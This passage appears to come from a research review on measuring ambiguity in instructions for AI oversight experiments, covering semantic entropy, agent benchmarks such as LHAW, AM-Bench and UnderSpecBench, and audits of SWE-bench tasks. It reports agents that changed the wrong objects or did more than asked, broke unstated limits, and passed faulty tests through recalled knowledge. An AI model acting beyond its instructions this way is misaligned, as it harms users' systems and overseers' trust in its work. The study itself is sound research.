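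Their experiments with small open models (8 to 14 billion parameters) fit the theory. Given two questions, they checked how often semantic entropy was higher for the one on which the model was further from the correct distribution. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Semantic entropy was right 73 to 91 percent of the time on TriviaQA, whose questions have one answer each, but only 52 to 59 percent and 57 to 67 percent on two sets of questions with several answers. When the correct answers were most varied, several measures did worse than guessing.

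Tomov and colleagues studied questions that would still have several correct answers after any clarification, so this is not direct evidence about ambiguous instructions. Heat is a correct answer to the fire-triangle question whoever asks it. In the complaints task, late parcels are a wrong answer if the manager meant the most severe problem. Wikipedia frequencies are also a poor guide to what people mean. The proof still applies to the complaints task, because it doesn't depend on why there are several correct answers.

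An ambiguous request may be more likely than an open question to produce agreement. *MAQA* (2024) found that uncertainty measures lost much less accuracy on ambiguous questions than on questions that require several answers. It suggests this is because most ambiguous questions still require only one answer. The complaints task, which is to say what to fix "first", also requires only one. More generally, *Position*, an ICML paper, argues that most uncertainty measures capture only how consistent a model is with itself, so they miss wrong answers that a model gives consistently.

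### Asking for interpretations explicitly

A model may detect an ambiguity that its answers don't show. *Knowing but Not Showing* tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, GPT-4.1 correctly identified 75.5 percent of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the same questions, it responded with a clarifying question to 0.3 percent, and no model did so for more than 5 percent. The instruction to answer probably discouraged clarifying questions, but sampling outputs also involves instructing the model to do the task, so the same gap is likely to appear.

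The 75.5 percent overstates how well GPT-4.1 can recognise ambiguity, because the model also called 51.8 percent of the unambiguous questions ambiguous. Its average accuracy across the two groups is 62 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and no other model in the study did noticeably better. Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in AmbigQA's labels, many of which Lee and colleagues disagreed with. Even so, asking a model for a yes-or-no judgement is not a reliable test of ambiguity.

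Six of the ten models became less likely to recognise ambiguous questions when given relevant passages from Wikipedia, perhaps because the passages made the questions look answerable. A model given the complaint log may therefore still miss ambiguities that a careful person would notice.

Asking a model to list interpretations works better than asking whether there are any, because people can check the list. Listing also found more answers than repeated sampling in Tang and colleagues' results. Fifty separate answers to a question from AmbigQA-HQ contained, on average, 58 percent of the valid answers that GPT-5.5 could give once the question was clarified, while a single request to list all the possible answers produced 69 percent. Since the model could give the missing answers after clarification, their absence from the fifty samples is good evidence against the assumption that a model acts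 on every interpretation it can answer.

The list still missed almost a third of the available answers. Weaker models have more trouble with false entries. Only 40 percent of the answers Qwen3-30B listed were on its reference list, compared with 79 percent for GPT-5.5. Working from the instruction is not reliable in itself either, since it was only slightly better than using answers in the comparison by Nahum and colleagues.

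### Using models from several families

Another option is to sample from models from different companies. This helps if one model always picks the late parcels and another always picks the charger. But if every model ranks problems by frequency, adding models will only make the false agreement look more convincing.

Richter and Papadakis give each model's rates separately, so their results don't show whether the three models settled on the same behaviour. With ten programs per task, Claude produced a single behaviour on 59.8 percent of the ambiguous MBPP tasks and Qwen3 on 73.0 percent, so on at least 32.8 percent of the tasks both models did. On one of those tasks, Claude's programs might all return the largest number while Qwen3's all return the largest whole number, and comparing the two models would then reveal the ambiguity.

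*Knowing but Not Showing* provides some evidence that different model families tend to miss the same kind of ambiguity. It sorted the ambiguities that models pointed out by type and compared them with those that people identified. Almost all the models, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family, mentioned questions of scope less often than people did. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", for example, could call for a continent, a front or a single battle. In the complaints task, models might miss that the manager could mean complaints about the whole company or only the online shop.

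GPT-5 sorted the models' explanations into types, so its own biases may have affected the result. The comparison also shows only which ambiguities the models mention. Two models could both fail to mention scope and still make different choices about it when they carry out a task.

Tomov and colleagues combined Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and used the disagreement among them to predict how far their combined answers were from the correct distribution. This worked 85 to 87 percent of the time on TriviaQA but only 50 to 60 percent on questions with several correct answers. Models can disagree because each gives a different correct answer, and they can agree because they all omit the same one. Disagreement between model families may therefore help find new interpretations, but the amount of disagreement is not a good measure of a task's ambiguity.

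A pilot study could test whether models share defaults. If people's interpretations of a task split 50, 30, 10 and 10 percent, three people picked at random would all choose the same one 0.5<sup>3</sup> + 0.3<sup>3</sup> + 0.1<sup>3</sup> + 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or about 15 percent, of the time. If three models from different families all chose the same interpretation on 60 percent of tasks with similar splits, they would agree far more often than three people would, and adding a fourth model would probably reveal little.

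### Adding people

People also act on one interpretation without mentioning the others. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations in which one person, the architect, told another, the builder, what to build. The builders hardly ever asked about ambiguous references and usually acted on an assumption. In one case, the architect asked for "the same thing" on the other side. The builder started without checking what that meant, then discovered that much of the structure had to be mirrored.

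A researcher therefore can't rely on either participants or a model to report that an instruction is ambiguous. People do, however, bring different backgrounds. The warehouse manager and the product-safety specialist may each be certain what "first" means, but asking both how they would choose a problem reveals two interpretations.

Such restatements are worth collecting even for tasks on which every model output agrees. If 30 percent of potential judges take "first" to mean most severe, five judges picked at random have an 83 percent chance of including at least one who does. Another 300 reports from a model that always ranks problems by frequency would not reveal that interpretation.

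## Measuring ambiguity in long agent tasks

An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching folders, running programs and sending messages. Instructions for agents often leave several choices open, and the number of interpretations grows quickly as those choices combine.

Suppose the manager tells an agent, "Summarise last quarter's complaints, say which problem drew the most, and send the report to the team." This version makes clear what "first" meant but leaves four other details open. The quarter may be a calendar or a financial one, the complaints may be those received or those resolved, and they may concern the online shop or the repair service. "The team" may be the warehouse staff, the product-safety staff or the senior managers. Three of these details have two possible readings and one has three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24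 interpretations if the readings can be combined freely. If all 24 are equally common, the entropy is log<sub>2</sub> 24, or 4.6 bits.

Ten people who restated this task would give about eight different interpretations on average, and two people would agree on everything only 4 percent of the time. By that measure, almost any long task looks hopelessly ambiguous. The count also gives every gap equal weight, although the manager can fix a wrong choice of team by forwarding an email, while a wrong choice of quarter makes the whole report useless.

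### Listing gaps and weighting them

As with the annotation forms, listing the gaps and measuring each one separately works better. If the gaps are independent, their entropies add up to the entropy of the whole task (1 + 1 + 1 + 1.6 = 4.6 bits), so measuring them separately loses no information. It also requires fewer people, since each gap has only two or three options.

The researcher can then weight each gap by its effect on the result. The table's second column shows the chance that two people choose different options, and the third shows the chance that such a difference changes whether the report is acceptable. The figures in the third column are invented.

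| Gap | Two people differ | A difference changes the verdict | Gap causes conflicting verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar or financial quarter | 50 percent | 90 percent | 45 percent |
| Complaints received or resolved | 50 percent | 30 percent | 15 percent |
| Online shop or repair service | 50 percent | 80 percent | 40 percent |
| Which team | 67 percent | 10 percent | 7 percent |

The chance that none of the gaps causes a conflict is 0.55 × 0.85 × 0.60 × 0.93, or 26 percent. This figure matters more for an oversight experiment than the 4 percent chance of complete agreement. The list also shows which gap to close, since specifying the quarter would raise the chance of no conflict to 48 percent, while naming the team would raise it only to 28 percent.

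This calculation assumes that the gaps are independent, which they often aren't. If the repair service reports only to the product-safety staff, choosing its complaints also determines who "the team" is. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ambig-SWE* that real agent tasks often have several interdependent gaps, which may emerge only during the work.

### Gaps that appear partway through

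The agent may open the complaint log and find that some complaints appear in both the shop's file and the repair service's. It then has to decide whether to count them twice, a question nobody could have foreseen from the instruction.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 programming and database tasks around such gaps. Each task has three to five gaps, and the agent can ask a simulated colleague about them. In one database task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" without being told how short a stop has to be. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the gaps when it could inspect the databases, and 11 percent when it saw only the instructions.

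The researchers designed these gaps to surface during the work, so the drop would probably be smaller for ordinary tasks. The drop still shows that a list based on the instruction alone can be very incomplete. A few trial runs may reveal gaps that annotators missed. One run isn't enough, because an agent that opens only the shop's file will never find the duplicates.

### How LHAW creates and classifies gaps

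LHAW, the method by Pu and colleagues that deletes parts of instructions, estimates the effect of a gap by running agents. It has five steps:

1. A language model splits a clear instruction into small pieces of information and labels each as goal, constraint, input or context.
2. The model scores each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for *criticality* (would the task fail without it?) and for *guessability* (could the agent work it out?).
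3. It removes one or two pieces, favouring those with a high value of criticality × (1 − guessability).
4. An agent attempts the shortened task several times.
5. The researchers compare the end states, meaning which of the benchmark's checkpoints each run passed.

In the complaints task, "a one-page summary" is part of the goal, "by number of complaints" is a constraint, the location of the log is an input, and who belongs to "the team" is context. The name of the output file would score 1 for criticality and 0 for guessability, so its priority would be 1. The agent can look through the folder for the name of an input file, so that name might have a guessability of 0.5 and a priority of 0.5.

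Pu and colleagues applied this to 13 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates office work at a software company. They produced 233 shortened variants and had Gemini 3 Flash attempt each one three times.

| Class | Rule | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | No run succeeds | 146 (63 percent) |
| Divergent | At least one run succeeds, and the end states differ | 54 (23 percent) |
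| Benign | At least one run succeeds, and all end states are the same | 15 (6 percent) |
| New task | No run succeeds, and all end states are the same | 18 (8 percent) |

The "new task" class covers deletions that leave a complete but different instruction, such as shortening "find all users aged 18 to 34" to "find all users". The researchers discarded these variants.

One experiment removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in MCP-Atlas, which require an agent to use a range of software tools. Five models solved 87 to 100 percent of the original tasks in at least one of three attempts. They solved 45 to 61 percent with one piece removed and 36 to 44 percent with two.

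The fall is large, but the exact figures are hard to generalise. Pu and colleagues chose half of the variants from the outcome-critical class, which makes success rarer. They also kept only original tasks that three of the five models had solved, so those models necessarily start at 100 percent. Each variant comes from a different original task, so comparing one removal with two also means comparing different tasks. For GPT-5.2, the difference was only 4 percentage points, which chance could easily produce among 100 variants.

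### What the classes measure

Failure on every run doesn't show that an instruction has several interpretations. If the checker expects a file called "april-payroll.xlsx" and the instruction no longer gives the name, every run will fail because a fact is missing. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out requests with several valid interpretations.

The agent may also fail because the task is hard. Gemini 3 Flash could not solve 4 of the 13 original tasks even with complete instructions. Any variant of those four would probably count as outcome-critical, whatever was missing from its instructions. If each task produced a similar number of variants, about 72 of the 233 came from those four tasks.

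A benign label doesn't show that an instruction is clear, either, because semantic collapse onto the intended interpretation would produce the same label.

Three runs are also very few. If the agent solves a variant 30 percent of the time, it has a 34 percent chance of failing all three runs, in which case the variant is labelled outcome-critical. A variant that the agent solves 80 percent of the time is about equally likely to be labelled benign or divergent.

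Using another agent may produce different classes. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repairs to real software, GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 outcome-critical variants and all of the divergent and benign ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45 percent of the outcome-critical variants. GPT-5.2's results are exactly what the classification rules imply for the agent whose runs decided the classes, so the labels probably reflect GPT-5.2 as much as the tasks.

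The way information is removed from a task also affects the results. When Pu and colleagues replaced the same pieces of TheAgentCompany tasks with vague phrases such as "the file" instead of deleting them, the number of outcome-critical variants rose from 146 to 173. They suggest that a vague phrase encourages the agent to make a confident assumption, while an obvious gap may alert it that something is missing.

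Finally, the rules overlap, because a variant whose three runs all fail in the same way fits both "outcome-critical" and "new task". A language model chooses between the labels by judging whether the runs completed the shortened instruction as written. This filter could discard some of the variants that matter most for an oversight study. For example, if the checker requires the financial quarter and every run uses the calendar quarter, the model may label the variant a new task, although people would disagree about which quarter the manager meant.

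Because of these problems, keeping the size of the effect is often more informative than reducing it to a class. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 84 LHAW variants by running agents with the full instruction, with a piece missing, and with that piece restored partway through. On MCP-Atlas, a missing goal lowered success from 80 to 40 percent, and a missing input lowered it from 57 to 33 percent. A missing constraint had no effect there, because agents solved only 12 percent of those tasks either way. On SWE-Bench Pro, a missing constraint lowered success from 81 to 56 percent. A weight estimated on one set of tasks may therefore be wrong for another.

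The effect also depends on when someone supplies the missing information. Success returned to 78 percent when the goal was restored after 10 percent of the work, but only to 50 percent when it was restored after 30 percent. For missing inputs, the corresponding success rates were 46 and 36 percent, the latter just 3 points above never restoring the input. Gulati and colleagues conclude that inputs remain useful until about halfway, but these figures suggest a faster decline. Some of the averages rest on very few tasks, so the timing is uncertain.

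### Separating ambiguity from missing information

LHAW removes information without distinguishing ambiguous instructions from incomplete ones. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) creates the two kinds separately. It adapts 48 tasks, such as setting directory permissions or producing a sales report, and includes seven versions of each, one complete and six with an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraint. One task is to count the lines in a file. When the goal is ambiguous, the agent is told to produce a suitable summary of the file, and when the goal is missing, the agent is told the file's name but not what to produce.

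Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. The evaluators checked separately whether the agent completed the intended task and whether it respected the intended limits, including limits no longer stated in the instruction. A run succeeded only if the agent did both.

| Version | Completed the task | Respected the limits | Did both |
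|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 percent | 98.7 percent | 76.5 percent |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 percent | 94.3 percent | 25.0 percent |
| Goal missing | 13.8 percent | 92.5 percent | 12.5 percent |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 percent | 91.7 percent | 27.8 percent |
| Context missing | 21.0 percent | 91.9 percent | 19.4 percent |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 percent | 46.6 percent | 33.7 percent |
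| Constraint missing | 77.5 percent | 4.7 percent | 0.0 percent |

Every agent that finished one of the tasks with a missing constraint broke a rule that nobody had told it about. An experimenter who looked only at completion would miss this and conclude that missing constraints are harmless. The agents failed even though the instructions did not admit several interpretations, since nothing in them suggested that a rule existed.

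Missing information lowered success more than ambiguity did in all three categories. The larger drop doesn't mean that the incomplete versions admit more interpretations, because the evaluators accept only the originally intended result. Success falls whenever agents do something else, however many interpretations the task admits. The incomplete versions may also omit more information than the ambiguous ones. For the sales report, the ambiguous version refers vaguely to the available sources, while the incomplete version gives no guidance on sources and doesn't say how to submit the report.

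Whether agents succeed more often with missing or ambiguous goals depends on how the researchers treat clarifying questions. An agent that stopped to ask one received no reply and usually failed. To estimate success with a full answer, Huang and colleagues replaced those runs with the same system's results on the complete version of the task. Success then rose to 36.6 percent for missing goals and 31.6 percent for ambiguous ones, reversing their order.

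A gap's effect also varied between systems. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success of the five models on complete instructions but the lowest on average across the six altered versions. Researchers who weight gaps by their effect should therefore measure that effect with the agent their participants will oversee, or with several agents if they haven't chosen one.

### Changing one part of the instruction by degrees

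UnderSpecBench varies the clarity of instructions in several steps. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built it from 69 families of DevOps tasks, which involve maintaining and running software, such as deleting an old version of some code or restarting a service. Each family has 32 instructions that vary in three ways:

- **Intent** (four levels): how clearly the user states the action.
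- **Target** (four levels): how precisely the user identifies the object, from its full name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several objects.
- **Blast radius** (two levels): whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one.

The computer system and the correct action stay the same across all 32, so differences in behaviour must come from the instruction. An automatic check compares the system before and after each run to detect what the agent changed.

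Vague targets caused the most errors. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that did exactly the right thing fell from 67.9 percent with a fully named target to 8.6 percent with the vaguest one. The share that changed a wrong object rose from 9.6 to 75.1 percent. Vague intent had a smaller effect, lowering the share of correct actions from 50.9 to 29.4 percent, and the blast radius made almost no difference.

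The paper's abstract reports that 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which the agent acted crossed a boundary, either by changing the wrong object or by doing more than necessary. Across all runs, the figure was 27.0 to 46.3 percent, depending on the combination of model and harness.

Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but did not consistently do so as the intent became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target is easier to ask about because the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means. Counting interpretations also works best for vague targets, because anyone can list the candidates, whereas a vague intent has no such list. For example, if the system has four old branches, "delete the old one" has four interpretations.

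### Whether agents notice what is missing

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether agents could tell complete instructions from incomplete ones. They took 500 software problem reports that people had judged sufficiently clear and had GPT-4o write a shorter, less detailed version of each. An agent received one version at random, and the researchers recorded whether it asked a question within its first three turns. It should ask only about the shorter versions, so guessing would be right half the time.

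They also varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. The table shows how often the decision to ask was correct.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Moderate encouragement | Strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 percent | 74 percent | 89 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60 percent | 84 percent | 76 percent |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48 percent | 47 percent | 52 percent |

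Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions, and Llama 3.1, when encouraged, asked them almost every time. These results reflect how readily a model asks as well as its ability to notice missing information. When the researchers required interaction, Qwen 3 Coder asked an average of six questions per problem and obtained more information than any other model, so it evidently could identify things worth asking about.

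### Removing information to test a measure

These experiments start with a clear task and remove something known, which also makes it possible to test measures of ambiguity. Nobody knows the true number of interpretations of an ordinary request. But if a researcher deletes "by number of complaints" from a clear instruction, a good measure should usually give the shortened version a higher value. The test works for restatements from people, semantic entropy, lists written by a model or any other method:

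1. Choose tasks with clear instructions and remove one piece of information from each.
2. Apply the measure to both versions, without telling annotators which one is the original.
3. Count the pairs in which the value rises, falls or stays the same.
4. Restore the information in different words and check that the value drops again.

As with the paired kitchen tasks in *AmbiK*, the number of pairs in which the measure falls matters as much as the number in which it rises. A measure that rises in 45 of 100 pairs and falls in 40 is hardly better than chance.

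When gaps are independent, the researcher can also check the size of the change. If the deletion leaves four equally common meanings, the effective number of interpretations should quadruple and the entropy rise by 2 bits, whatever other gaps the task has. The researcher can use people's restatements to check whether the four meanings are equally common.

A measure could pass this test for the wrong reason, such as responding to length. The short problem reports in Ambig-SWE differ obviously from the originals in style and detail. Researchers should therefore include pairs in which one version is shorter but contains the same information, and check that the measure changes little between them. Varying the blast radius in UnderSpecBench provides a similar control. It changes how much damage a mistake would do but not which object or action the user means, so an interpretation count should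 stay roughly the same.

The deletion also needs checking, because another sentence may reveal what was removed. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes SpecGap, a test that deletes several conditions from a program's specification and then checks that the remaining text doesn't reveal them. Trinh and colleagues check this by running agents. They keep a task only if agents solve it at most 5 percent of the time without the missing information and at least one model solves it nearly 90 percent of the time with everything restored. This rule is too strict for testing a measure of ambiguity, because it excludes gaps that agents sometimes fill correctly by luck, as they might when choosing between two quarters.

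Because the researcher knows what is missing, they can check which gaps a list contains as well as how many. SpecGap does this for monitors, systems that oversee an agent's work, by testing whether they can identify what the document leaves unspecified. In one of its examples, the missing rule says how to score unanswered questions, and the choice of rule can reverse a ranking of models. A monitor that instead reported a gap about file formats would get the count right but miss the problem. The researcher still can't assume that such extra gaps are false, because the original document may have had gaps that nobody noticed.

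Deleting information from a task does not guarantee that people will interpret it differently. If everyone still assumes the deleted meaning, a count of interpretations that stays at 1 is correct. Having several people restate both versions of at least some tasks would help check for this. Researchers should also report results separately for ambiguous and incomplete versions, as in AM-Bench, because a count means little when the missing fact is a file name.

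Gaps that researchers create in instructions may be easier to detect than natural ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened problem reports with real underspecified ones and found that the real reports had more code, error messages, links and half-finished sentences. A measure that works on edited instructions should also be tried on requests from real users. These requests have no complete version to compare with, so researchers would have to ask the users what they meant.

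## Using the measures to screen and group tasks in oversight studies

Researchers already screen tasks for ambiguity, usually by asking people whether each task is clear. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) did this for the reading questions that the first sandwiching trial later used. Annotators read a whole article, answered 20 multiple-choice questions about it and said whether each question was "answerable and unambiguous". They could also say that two or more options were equally correct, or that the question's meaning was unclear.

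Three annotators checked each training question, and five checked each question meant for developing or testing models. Pang and colleagues kept a question only if more than half the annotators chose the same answer and more than half rated the question clear. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 passed (88 percent). New annotators then reviewed 367 questions from the final set and rated 98.5 percent clear.

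A majority rule lets through questions that a sizeable minority finds unclear. If one person in three would call a question ambiguous, a majority of three annotators would still pass it 74 percent of the time. Annotators also earned a bonus when both their answer and their clarity rating matched the majority's. Since most questions were clear, annotators who were unsure had a better chance of earning the bonus if they rated a question clear.

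### How OpenAI screened SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests whether AI agents can fix reported problems in open-source software. The agent sees the problem report and the code, and hidden tests decide whether its fix is correct. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers screened 1,699 of these tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on two scales, one for how underspecified the report was and one for whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three developers rated it 2 or 3 on either scale.

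The developers flagged 38.3 percent of tasks for an underspecified report and 61.1 percent for unfair tests. These and other faults led to the removal of 68.3 percent of the tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest. The two flags must have overlapped on at least 38.3 + 61.1 − 68.3 = 31.1 percent of tasks, so at most 7.2 percent had an underspecified report but acceptable tests.

The 38.3 percent also depends heavily on the rule for combining ratings. If three developers each independently flagged 15 percent of the reports, about 39 percent of the reports would have at least one flag. A task that one person in three finds unclear has a 30 percent chance of passing OpenAI's rule, compared with 74 percent under QuALITY's. OpenAI acknowledges that its rule probably removes too many tasks, but prefers that to keeping faulty ones.

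GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 percent on the original benchmark to 33.2 percent on the screened one. OpenAI checked whether the screened tasks were simply easier by comparing scores on tasks that the developers expected to take similar amounts of time. Scores rose within these groups too, most clearly in the two easiest, which suggests that the screen removed tasks that agents could not reasonably solve.

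### Unclear instructions and faulty tests

Some faulty tasks passed this careful screening. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them, or 59.4 percent. Those 82 tasks are 16 percent of the benchmark's 500, so at least that share of the benchmark was faulty. The 59.4 percent rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that o3 had not solved consistently.

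In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One report is a request for a diagram tool to show type information, but the tests fail any solution that lacks a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the report. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for behaviour that the report didn't describe. For example, one report describes a single missing solution to an equation, but the tests also cover two other problems that the original programmers fixed at the same time. Another 5.1 percent had miscellaneous faults.

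An interpretation count would probably miss both of these examples, because developers could agree completely on what each report asks for. It would be more likely to flag a task that OpenAI discussed in 2024. In that task, a user reports that the software ignores a setting called "copy" and asks, "Is there anything I am missing?" Developers may disagree about whether this is a bug or intended behaviour. But they would not guess that the tests require a particular warning message, which the maintainers agreed on in a discussion the agent can't see.

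In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, are also broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark), and engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so both figures exclude any broken tasks the filter missed.

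The category that OpenAI called "wide tests" in February became "underspecified prompts" in July. Either name is reasonable, because adding the requirement to the instruction or deleting the check would fix the mismatch. But readers could take the new name to mean that engineers found the wording unclear. The table separates the kinds of fault and gives an equivalent for the complaints task, in which an expert scores the report.

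| Fault | Equivalent in the complaints task | Would people's restatements reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Several plausible interpretations | "First" could mean most frequent or most severe | Yes |
| The scoring requires something the instruction omits | The expert also expects a forecast for next quarter | Rarely, since few people would think of it |
| The scoring is too strict | The expert accepts only a report that uses the word "recall" | No |
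| The scoring is too lax | The expert passes any report that names a problem | No |

A study therefore needs two checks. People who see only the instruction say what it means, and someone who also sees the scoring rule checks that the two match. In its July audit, OpenAI also gave the investigating agents the surrounding code, because an instruction that looks ambiguous by itself may be clear to someone who knows the project's conventions.

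### Four premises

Using an ambiguity measure to choose or group the tasks in an oversight experiment depends on four premises:

1. The measure reflects how the study's own judges interpret the task.
2. Differences in interpretation distort the result that the study is meant to produce.
3. Ambiguity can be separated from difficulty.
4. The tasks that remain still represent the work that the researchers care about.

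Each is open to objection, and evidence for one says little about the others.

### Do the measures reflect the judges?

The people who rate a task's clarity may understand the task differently from those who later judge the outputs. QuALITY's annotators read each article in full before rating the questions, whereas participants in the sandwiching trial had five minutes to consult it. Someone who has skimmed an article may think two answers are defensible when a careful reader would accept only one.

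How much scorers agree can depend heavily on how well they know the work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a small trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which several people scored attempts to fix problems in METR's own software. The scores of people who maintained the software correlated at 88 to 91 percent, compared with 50 to 60 percent for outside contractors. The maintainers may have known what counted as an acceptable fix, or they may have been better at finding mistakes. Either way, agreement among maintainers would poorly predict agreement among contractors.

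Models are another doubtful substitute for people. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the rating instructions made model judges agree more with each other but not with people. Agreement among models is therefore not enough to show that people will agree. Similarly, semantic collapse can hide an ambiguity from anyone who looks only at one model's outputs.

Labels from the people who designed a task need checking too. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) asked outside volunteers to judge instructions for simulated office work and concluded that some of the designers' ambiguity labels "remain contestable". It also had three people choose what to do in 29 of the tasks, and they mostly asked before acting when an instruction was labeled ambiguous. This supports the labels, but "ask first" was one of the options they were given, which may have led them to ask when they would otherwise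 have made an assumption.

These objections are reasons to collect restatements from the population the participants will come from, and one from the expert. Ambiguity can still be measured, but a task that a benchmark labels "unambiguous" can't be assumed to be unambiguous to every group of judges.

### How ambiguity changes the result

Suppose a study compares two oversight methods on 100 tasks, 60 clear and 40 ambiguous, and scores each method by the percentage of its verdicts that are correct.

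| | 60 clear tasks | 40 ambiguous tasks | All 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90 | 50 | 74 |
| Method B | 70 | 50 | 62 |
| Gap | 20 | 0 | 12 |

The pooled gap is 12 points, although method A is 20 points better whenever the participant and the expert judge the same thing. Another study with the same methods but 80 ambiguous tasks would find a gap of 4 points. The two results would seem to conflict about the methods, even though the studies differ only in their tasks.

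Ambiguity usually shrinks the measured gap between methods without eliminating it. Interpretations of the complaints task split 50, 30, 10 and 10 percent, so a participant and an expert picked independently share one 36 percent of the time. If method A is 20 points better when they share an interpretation and no better otherwise, the expected gap on that task is 0.36 × 20, or 7.2 points. If all 40 ambiguous tasks had this split, the pooled gap would be about 15 points instead of 12.

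The premise fails when different interpretations lead to the same verdict. It also fails when a method is supposed to help people find the intended interpretation. If method A prompts participants to ask the manager what "first" means, they will share the expert's interpretation more often. This benefit would appear in the ambiguous tasks, so removing them would be unfair to method A. Researchers therefore need to decide beforehand whether good oversight includes resolving ambiguity.

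Ambiguity can also raise scores. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the problem report didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled that option from the software's release notes in its reasoning. A participant who accepted this model's work without checking it would get full marks. The best model on SWE-bench Pro passed 80.3 percent of the tasks. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

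*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that ambiguity can change which system looks best. It studies how researchers choose a model to replace human raters. Researchers usually collect one rating from each person, combine the ratings into a single correct label for each item, and pick the model that matches these labels most often. A rater who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable has to pick one. If these raters mostly pick "toxic" and a model mostly picks "not toxic", the model will seem to disagree with them even though it would also rate either label as reasonable.

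Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models on rating online comments. The usual method selected a model that performed up to 34 percent worse than the one selected when they allowed for several reasonable ratings. The study didn't involve people overseeing a stronger system, so the size of the effect may not carry over to oversight. But an oversight experiment that compares each participant with one reference verdict per task also fails to allow for several reasonable answers.

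### Can ambiguity be separated from difficulty?

Screening out ambiguous tasks can accidentally remove hard ones. QuALITY counted a question as hard if most people got it wrong after 45 seconds with the article, so the definition of difficulty did not depend on the clarity ratings. Annotators rated 92.8 percent of the hard questions clear, compared with 95.1 percent of the easy ones. This 2.3-point difference is too small to have changed the collection much.

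SWE-bench Verified seems to have lost far more. The developers estimated how long each task would take assuming it had no faults, which is a sensible way to keep difficulty separate from faults. They expected 377 of the 1,699 tasks, about 22 percent, to take more than an hour. OpenAI tried to include as many of these as possible in the final set, but it contains only 45. If those 45 are all the long tasks that passed, the screen kept 12 percent of the long tasks and 37 percent of the short ones.

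Long tasks may have fared worse because they really are less clear. A longer fix involves more decisions, so more details can be missing from the report or wrong in the tests. In that case, the screen worked as intended but still left a benchmark of mostly short tasks. Good measurement can't prevent this, because the same tasks are both ambiguous and difficult.

Researchers can more confidently attribute failures to missing information if they start with tasks that models can solve with all the information present. Before removing any information, Pu and colleagues narrowed 417 suitable SWE-bench Pro tasks to the 100 that each of three models solved at least once in three attempts. But this left a much smaller sample, and tasks that models can already do are not the ones that most need oversight.

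### METR's messiness ratings

METR has rated tasks on a related property it calls messiness. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work harder than benchmark tasks, such as a changing environment or the need to coordinate several processes at once. Two contractors and a researcher marked which features each software or research task had, and a task's messiness score was the number of features marked. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8.

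Two of the features are close to ambiguity. One applies when an output can meet every stated condition and still be useless for its purpose, provided the scoring checks for this. The other, "non explicit scoring description", applies when the instructions don't fully state how the work will be scored and this leaves someone unsure how to proceed. Asking how many days March 2022 had would not qualify, because nobody needs the scoring rule to answer.

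On the tasks in METR's HCAST collection, each point of messiness lowered agents' success by roughly 8 percent, after allowing for how long the task took people. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that task length did not. The researchers also split the tasks into a messier group and a less messy one. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups.

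Grouping METR's tasks by messiness was useful even though the groups improved at the same rate, because a single average could not have shown whether progress was limited to tidy tasks. If METR had dropped the messier tasks, it could not have answered that question.

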